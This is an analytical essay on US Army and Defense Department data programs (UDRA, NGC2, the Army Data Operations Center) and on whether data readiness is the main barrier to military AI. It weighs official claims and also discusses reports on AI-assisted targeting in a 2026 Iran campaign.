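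The date for making companies comply changed more than once. In October 2022, Swanson expected to start including the architecture in requests for proposals during the 2023 fiscal year. The August 2023 Signal article gives the date as 2024, provided the Army completed its verification first. Version 1.0 came out in March 2024, signed by the Army's acquisition chief and chief information officer. Swanson then said it was "going to be required for at least our new programs" (Schere, 2024, *Army releases first version of Unified Data Reference Architecture*). The Army had not yet decided which existing programs should change. It opened a cloud-based lab where companies could test their products against the rules.

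The Army still talks about a data mesh, but less about UDRA. In June 2026, it chose the defense company Anduril to lead work on a common data layer for its new command system, with an "edge-to-cloud data mesh" built on software from Anduril and Palantir. The announcement doesn't mention UDRA, and neither do seven Signal articles on the command system since mid-2025. The Army may still apply UDRA's rules, but it no longer presents them as part of its main data project.

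### Next Generation Command and Control

That project is Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2). Commanders have used different systems for artillery, supplies, airspace and other functions, and the Army wants to replace them with applications that share the same data. Rey put the number of systems at 13 in 2025. NGC2 has four layers, which Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis of the 4th Infantry Division describes in AFCEA's *The U.S. Army’s Next Generation Command and Control Is ‘Ready,’ Leader Says*. Radios and other links carry the data, an infrastructure layer gathers the feeds, a data layer makes them available, and soldiers work in the applications on top. Ellis wanted soldiers to spend their time in the applications, "not having to fight the data layer".

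Signal has followed the system closely, reporting problems as well as progress. In AFCEA's *Revolutionizing the Future of Mission Command* (2025), project co-lead Col. Matthew Skaggs said the Army did not want to be "locked into one big prime vendor". That August, Brig. Gen. Michael Kaloostian told a conference audience that the prototype was "not perfect. It's not even close", according to AFCEA's *The Never-Ending Journey To Revolutionize Command and Control* (2025).

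The largest test, in July 2026 at Fort Irwin in California, involved nearly 9,000 soldiers. AFCEA's *Army Establishes the Way Forward With NGC2 Ecosystem* (2026) describes more than 2,000 fire missions and a network that kept working under constant interference, but also equipment that had power supply problems in the heat. Ellis reported a 60 percent increase in the volume of fire, based on what one leader saw at the exercise. That leader didn't know the reason, but Ellis credited better targeting and use of data. The article gives no baseline for the 60 percent, and Ellis's division had practised with the system for ten months, which could account for some of the gain. A higher volume of fire also doesn't show that more of it hit the right targets.

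Skaggs's concern about suppliers is unresolved. By August 2026 NGC2 had 45 applications and more than 60 vendors, so there is competition in the top layer. Replacing the company that leads the common data layer would be much harder, because every application depends on that layer. The Army expanded its use of NGC2 anyway. Lawrence (2026) reported in September, in *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*, that the corps was getting the system.

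### The Army Data Operations Center

In trials of NGC2, units also struggled to reach data the Army already had. During one exercise in Colorado, delays in an Army intelligence platform disrupted the 4th Infantry Division's targeting. The division's small data teams spent so long looking for the cause that they neglected other work, according to DefenseScoop's *Inside the Army’s new data operations center* (2026).

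Rey had already suggested that the Army might need a dedicated organisation for such problems. On April 3, 2026, the Army opened the Army Data Operations Center as a 180-day pilot under Army Cyber Command. Officials call it a "9-1-1" for data. Units submit requests to a team on call day and night, which sorts out what is wrong. Harder cases go to senior data engineers, and a third group works on policy, the center's authority and ways to host AI models. The center serves divisions and larger commands, and received seven requests in its first five days.

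Many of the problems were administrative. Breaking Defense's *Army Data Operations Center is open for requests* (2026) reports that Kaloostian, the center's first director, blamed "the red tape and the bureaucracy" for most of the frustration. Units had to make several access requests to connect data held in different cloud systems, and had no help desk to call. Rey, by then a lieutenant general, said at the launch, "We don't have a data problem. We have a data management problem." Rey's complaint differs from Ziskin's in McLean that the data often doesn't exist, and from Martell's about labels. The need for an emergency number also suggests that the Army's mesh was far from complete, since users of a working self-service platform would rarely need one.

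In August, Chiulli told TechNet Augusta that the center was already having a positive effect, but Signal's article gives no figures. In November, the center's deputy, Chad Nash, told an AFCEA data forum that problems that had taken perhaps two months to solve at the beginning now took days, and that AI agents had taken over some of the paperwork (Harper, 2026, *Army extends ADOC pilot by a year*). The claim about speed should be easy to check if the Army publishes data from the center's request system showing how many requests it closes and how long each one takes.

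The Army has extended the pilot to October 1, 2027, partly because it needs time to create permanent posts for work that borrowed staff now do. The center's current director, Col. Reginald Evans, recommends making it permanent. At the launch, Kaloostian said nobody could know "whether a centralized capability in the future is even needed".

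## Is data readiness the main barrier to military AI?

Rey and Kaloostian blamed poor management and red tape for the Army's trouble with data. Other officials put the blame on data itself, and some describe it as the main barrier to military AI. That description could mean any of these claims:

- **AI needs good data.** A model gives bad results if its developers train or test it on bad data, or if it runs on bad data in service.
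- **Data must come first.** The department should put its data in order before it adopts AI.
- **Data is the biggest obstacle.** Bad data holds back military AI more than networks, staff, money or rules do.

Almost nobody disputes that AI needs good data, but that doesn't mean data must come first. A unit could start with a modest tool and improve its data while using it. Even if data did have to come first, something else might be harder to fix. To show that data is the biggest obstacle, someone would have to compare it with the others, for example by finding out why each of a set of AI projects stalled.

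### Barriers named in Signal

Signal's articles show which barriers officials mention, but not how much each one matters. Some officials raise concerns other than data. In AFCEA's *Official Outlines Next AI Areas of Focus Within the U.S. Army* (2025), Rey asks about AI for front-line units, "Do we need it?" AFCEA's *DOW To Become an 'AI-First' Warfighting Force* (January 2026) summarises a memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised to remove red tape.

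| Source | Speaker and office | Barrier named | Claim supported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AFCEA, 2020 | Unnamed Army leaders | Data the Army can't find, tag or protect | None (AI appears as a tool for tidying data) |
| Seffers, 2020 | Dana Deasy, department CIO | None (data is "ammunition") | None |
| AFCEA, 2023 | Maj. Gen. Jeth Rey, Army network modernisation | Untagged data, as an obstacle to zero trust | None about AI |
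| AFCEA, 2025 | No speaker (DISA's data strategy) | None, but links data work to AI | AI needs good data |
| AFCEA, 2025 | Lt. Gen. Jeth Rey, Army | Doubt about where front-line units need AI | None |
| AFCEA, January 2026 | Pete Hegseth, defense secretary | Red tape | None |
| AFCEA, 2026 | Gabe Chiulli, Army Enterprise Cloud Management Agency | Networks | None |
| AFCEA, 2026 | Lt. Col. Andy Ziskin, Army AI Integration Center | Data that doesn't exist | AI needs good data |
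| AFCEA, 2026 | Delester Brown Jr., Army National Guard Bureau | "The human element" | None |
| AFCEA, August 2026 | Col. John Hosey, Army Cyber School | "Data bottlenecks" and "institutional collisions" | AI needs good data, weakly |
| AFCEA, August 2026 | Gabe Chiulli, acting Army CIO | Policy, scarce AI capacity, unconnected systems | AI needs good data, in part |

The sample comes from searches for articles about data and AI, so data is likely to appear more often in it than in Signal's AI coverage as a whole. Even so, nobody in the table argues that the department must fix its data before adopting AI or ranks data above the other obstacles. The searches found no article from 2019, 2021, 2022 or 2024 that named a barrier to AI.

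Speakers may tend to name the barrier closest to their own work. Chiulli named networks while working for the Army's cloud agency and talked mostly about policy after becoming acting CIO. Brown, who is both chief data officer and chief AI officer of the Guard Bureau, is an exception because he named people as the barrier. Hosey's remark about bottlenecks is weak evidence because the August article doesn't explain what they are or what they delay.

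### The case for putting data first

At a conference in San Antonio on December 13, 2022, eight months after taking over the CDAO, Martell argued for fixing data first. He said AI the department could rely on needed a foundation of "really high-quality data", according to Defense News. The office had originally expected to produce modeling tools, but it now planned to "get the data right", provide analytics on top of it, and help others build and use models.

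Martell was also convinced that most people who asked for AI really wanted "a really good dashboard that just tells them where their stuff is". An officer who needs to find 400 trucks can do so without a predictive model, using current location records in one place and software to display them. This is a good argument for working on data, but it suggests that some requests for AI could be met without it.

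The Defense News article also reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted more than 685 AI projects under way in the department by early 2021. Bad data had therefore not stopped people from starting projects, but the count doesn't show how many ever reached users. If few did, bad data may have been one reason.

The Department of Defense's *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* (2023) repeats Martell's sequence in its "AI Hierarchy of Needs", a pyramid with quality data at the bottom, analytics and metrics in the middle, and "Responsible AI" at the top. The CDAO's timeline describes the pyramid as "prioritizing precursors necessary for sustainable AI at scale". The strategy formally superseded the 2020 Data Strategy but kept its seven goals, and the department has apparently not issued a newer strategy for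 data alone.

But the strategy allows work on the upper layers to begin before the base of the pyramid is complete. It calls for "learning by doing", with the department improving its data "through use". In one of its examples, someone who wants an advanced decision model could start with a simpler dashboard and use it to work out better questions. Use can improve data by exposing errors. If a dashboard shows 40 trucks at a depot that holds 12, somebody has a reason to correct the records. The pyramid also doesn't show which layer is hardest to build. In the foreword, Hicks lists network infrastructure alongside data quality as work that remains.

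*Building a DoD Data Economy*, a January 2024 study by the Defense Innovation Board, offers the most substantial support for the importance of data. The board, then chaired by Michael Bloomberg, advises the defense secretary from outside the department. Over 90 days, it consulted almost 100 data leaders from the services, the combatant commands and other parts of the department. It also heard from technology companies, defense contractors, start-ups and universities. The study cites many of its interviewees anonymously, which probably made them more candid.

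The board reported, citing one interviewee, that the Postal Service was sometimes still the fastest and most reliable network for moving large amounts of data. A naval architect said that most results from before the 1990s from towing tanks, where engineers test model ships, existed only on paper. Unlike the data Ziskin wanted, these results exist, but somebody would have to digitise them before a developer could train a model on them.

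The board concluded that data access was "the central enterprise-level obstacle" to sharing and using data. This finding is about data rather than AI, and it is nearly circular, since people can't use data they can't get. The board was studying how to build a "data economy", so it had little reason to compare data with other obstacles to AI. It also drew heavily on people who manage data for a living.

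The board's criticism of the data decrees is more informative. It said components had found them hard to apply because of "unfocused implementation". Existing guidance lacked detailed technical instructions, and too many front-line systems still had no interface that let other software access their data. More than two years passed before Hicks began routine, data-based evaluations of her senior staff. The board credited the decrees with helping to centralise data management faster, and it reported that Advana had grown from 40,000 to 111,000 registered users under the CDAO. But it wrote that the department "does not need more data strategies" and should carry out the ones it had.

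### Other barriers

Any barriers to military AI that would remain if all of the department's data were in perfect order are alternatives to data readiness as the main barrier. The rest are part of the data problem or causes of it.

Classification rules are mostly a cause of poor data readiness. The Defense Innovation Board called the department's classification guidance "broken" because some of it was missing and some was full of errors. Staff who don't know how secret a file is have good reason to leave it where it is, so it never reaches a developer. Users also complained that most of the CDAO's data products were available only on the unclassified network. Secrecy also affects the AI software, because the department has to make it available on each network. AFCEA's *Promoting Faith in AI for National Security*, which covers an April 2026 symposium, describes how the Maven Smart System,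 an AI-enabled system used in targeting, had to expand across unclassified, secret and top-secret networks, as well as separate environments for allies and for special access programs.

The staff shortage is partly a shortage of people to manage data. One person told the board that the department was not prepared to employ enough data stewards, curators and architects, and without them data stays in poor condition. But even with perfect data, the department would still need people who can build AI tools or judge their output. In AFCEA's *DOW, DIA Stress and Invest in AI Needs for the Future* (2026), CDAO head Cameron Stanley says young specialists see little reason to work for the government when they could do the same job for a contractor. AFCEA's *The Department of the Air Force Considers the Role of AI* describes a need for skills in machine learning and large language models.

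Unit structure also matters. Myers (2026) reported in *The Army wants its units to use more data* that many units aren't built to do so. At TechNet Augusta in August, Maj. Gen. Mark Miles, deputy commanding general of the Army Cyber Center of Excellence and Fort Gordon, asked where in a corps, division or brigade the Army should put the people who move and secure data, according to AFCEA. He also expected units to need their own data storage and computing power when an enemy cuts their connections. Better records at headquarters would not settle where to put those people or supply that equipment.

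Procurement rules cause some of the department's data problems. The board found that programs rarely reward contractors for good data, and that contractors often lose revenue when they open up their systems. It proposed that Congress require clear terms on data rights and interoperability in every supplier agreement. Such terms would make more data available but would not shorten the time it takes to buy an AI product.

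Of these barriers, software approval depends least on data readiness, and even perfect data would do little to shorten the delays it causes. Data engineers told the board they could not get basic tools such as Python and GitHub on department computers. Some staff could not finish programming courses the department had paid for because its machines blocked the software they needed. In one Army Reserve exercise, approving and installing software took a month.

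Approval rules can also leave the department with less data. A service member told the board about airmen who had proposed apps and, in some cases, already written them. After cybersecurity staff objected, the airmen went "back to pen and paper". If a unit keeps its maintenance records on paper for five years because of one refusal, a developer will later find five years of data missing. The barriers are hard to rank because fixing the data often means first changing a contract, a classification guide or a software rule.

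The department's January 2026 AI strategy addresses several barriers together. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's summary for contractors, highlights the strategy's "aggressive data-access mandates". These suggest that the department's leaders still saw access as a serious problem almost five years after Hicks had ordered data owners to share. AFCEA's Signal article on the strategy leaves out the mandates. It names red tape as the obstacle and lists "combat-proven operational data" from two decades of operations among areas for investment, so a reader could easily conclude that data was now mainly an asset.

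### Chatbots arrived before the data was ready

The spread of commercial chatbots is strong evidence against the claim that data must come first. The department offered them to its personnel through GenAI.mil while the Air Force still described most of its data as undiscoverable and inaccessible. The Army had started earlier. AFCEA's *U.S. Army Launches Generative AI Platform in Groundbreaking Move* describes the service-wide deployment of a platform from Ask Sage, which staff used to write code and analyse data. AFCEA's *Army’s New AI/LLM Tools Boost Productivity* covers the first months of the Army Enterprise LLM Workspace.

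By April 2026, people had used a CDAO tool to create 100,000 AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps for a user. Robert Malpass, a deputy head of the CDAO, also said that demand for training had exceeded expectations, according to AFCEA. At the same event, Andrew Mapes said the data layer beneath Advana's applications was something "we are looking to modernize". The agents had therefore spread before that work was finished. That figure doesn't show how many agents people still used or whether the agents' answers were right.

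This was possible because the models were already trained. The data a chatbot still needs from the department depends on the task. If an officer pastes in a report and asks for a summary, the chatbot needs only the report. If the officer asks for the current rule on storing lithium batteries, software must first search the department's documents and add the relevant passages to the question. The search needs a good catalogue, a way to tell current rules from cancelled ones, and security tags that keep out files the officer may not open. If the search finds the current rule for only 70 of 100 questions, even a flawless model can base only those 70 answers on the current rule.

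To answer how many batteries a brigade has, an AI tool needs a live connection to the brigade's supply records and a clear definition of "on hand". An agent that can order more batteries also needs permission to change records, and a data error could then lead to a bad purchase as well as a wrong answer. To check any of these tools, the department needs test questions with reliable answers.

Officials are trying to make these connections. At the 2026 summit where Stanley spoke about recruitment, Maj. Gen. Robert Kinney of the Defense Intelligence Agency said the agency was linking some older datasets to AI through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside data and tools. According to AFCEA, Stanley described being able to use leading commercial models on the department's own data as a benefit of GenAI.mil.

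For this kind of AI, poor data limits what people can do with a tool more than whether they adopt it. In August 2026 Chiulli described a different constraint on adoption. Demand for tokens, the units in which AI services measure use, was outpacing supply, and Army leaders were joking that people had to come to him for them. He also said that the Army's policies "don't make sense" for much of what it wanted to do with AI agents. For models that must learn from the department's own examples, such as one that predicts gearbox failures, missing data can still prevent a project from starting.

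### Bad data as a danger

Bad data can be a barrier that delays AI or keeps it out of service, but it can also cause harm through a system already in use. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026, may offer an example. Maven, which the software company Palantir supplies, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

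Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, so AI's role, if any, remains unsettled.

The reports of outdated intelligence and Palantir's denial could both be accurate. If a target list records a building as military and a school later moves in, software could read the entry and map the building correctly, yet still recommend a strike on the school. Data readiness would include recording the date when somebody last checked the building. But someone would also have to look at that date, and commanders would need a rule that stops the strike if the date is too old. If officers ignored warnings, as the press reports suggest, better records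 alone might not have saved the children.

Speed leaves less time for such checks. Stanley told the summit that, according to the Army's artillery school, a corps-level team can handle 13 or 14 targets a day. He said forces in Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran, were handling "more than 1,000 a day", or 13,000 in 38 days. That total averages about 340 a day, so 1,000 probably describes the busiest days, and Stanley was comparing one corps-level team with a whole campaign. At 1,000 a day, a new target would come up every 86 seconds on average, though many teams can work at once. AFCEA's article reports this pace as a success and does not mention Minab.

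If the press reports are right, the military used AI in the war despite outdated data, and using that data contributed to the harm. This supports the claim that AI needs good data, but weakens the case that bad data is mainly a barrier to adoption. It also complicates Hegseth's promise to remove red tape, because some approval steps only cause delay, but others may be when somebody checks how old the data is.
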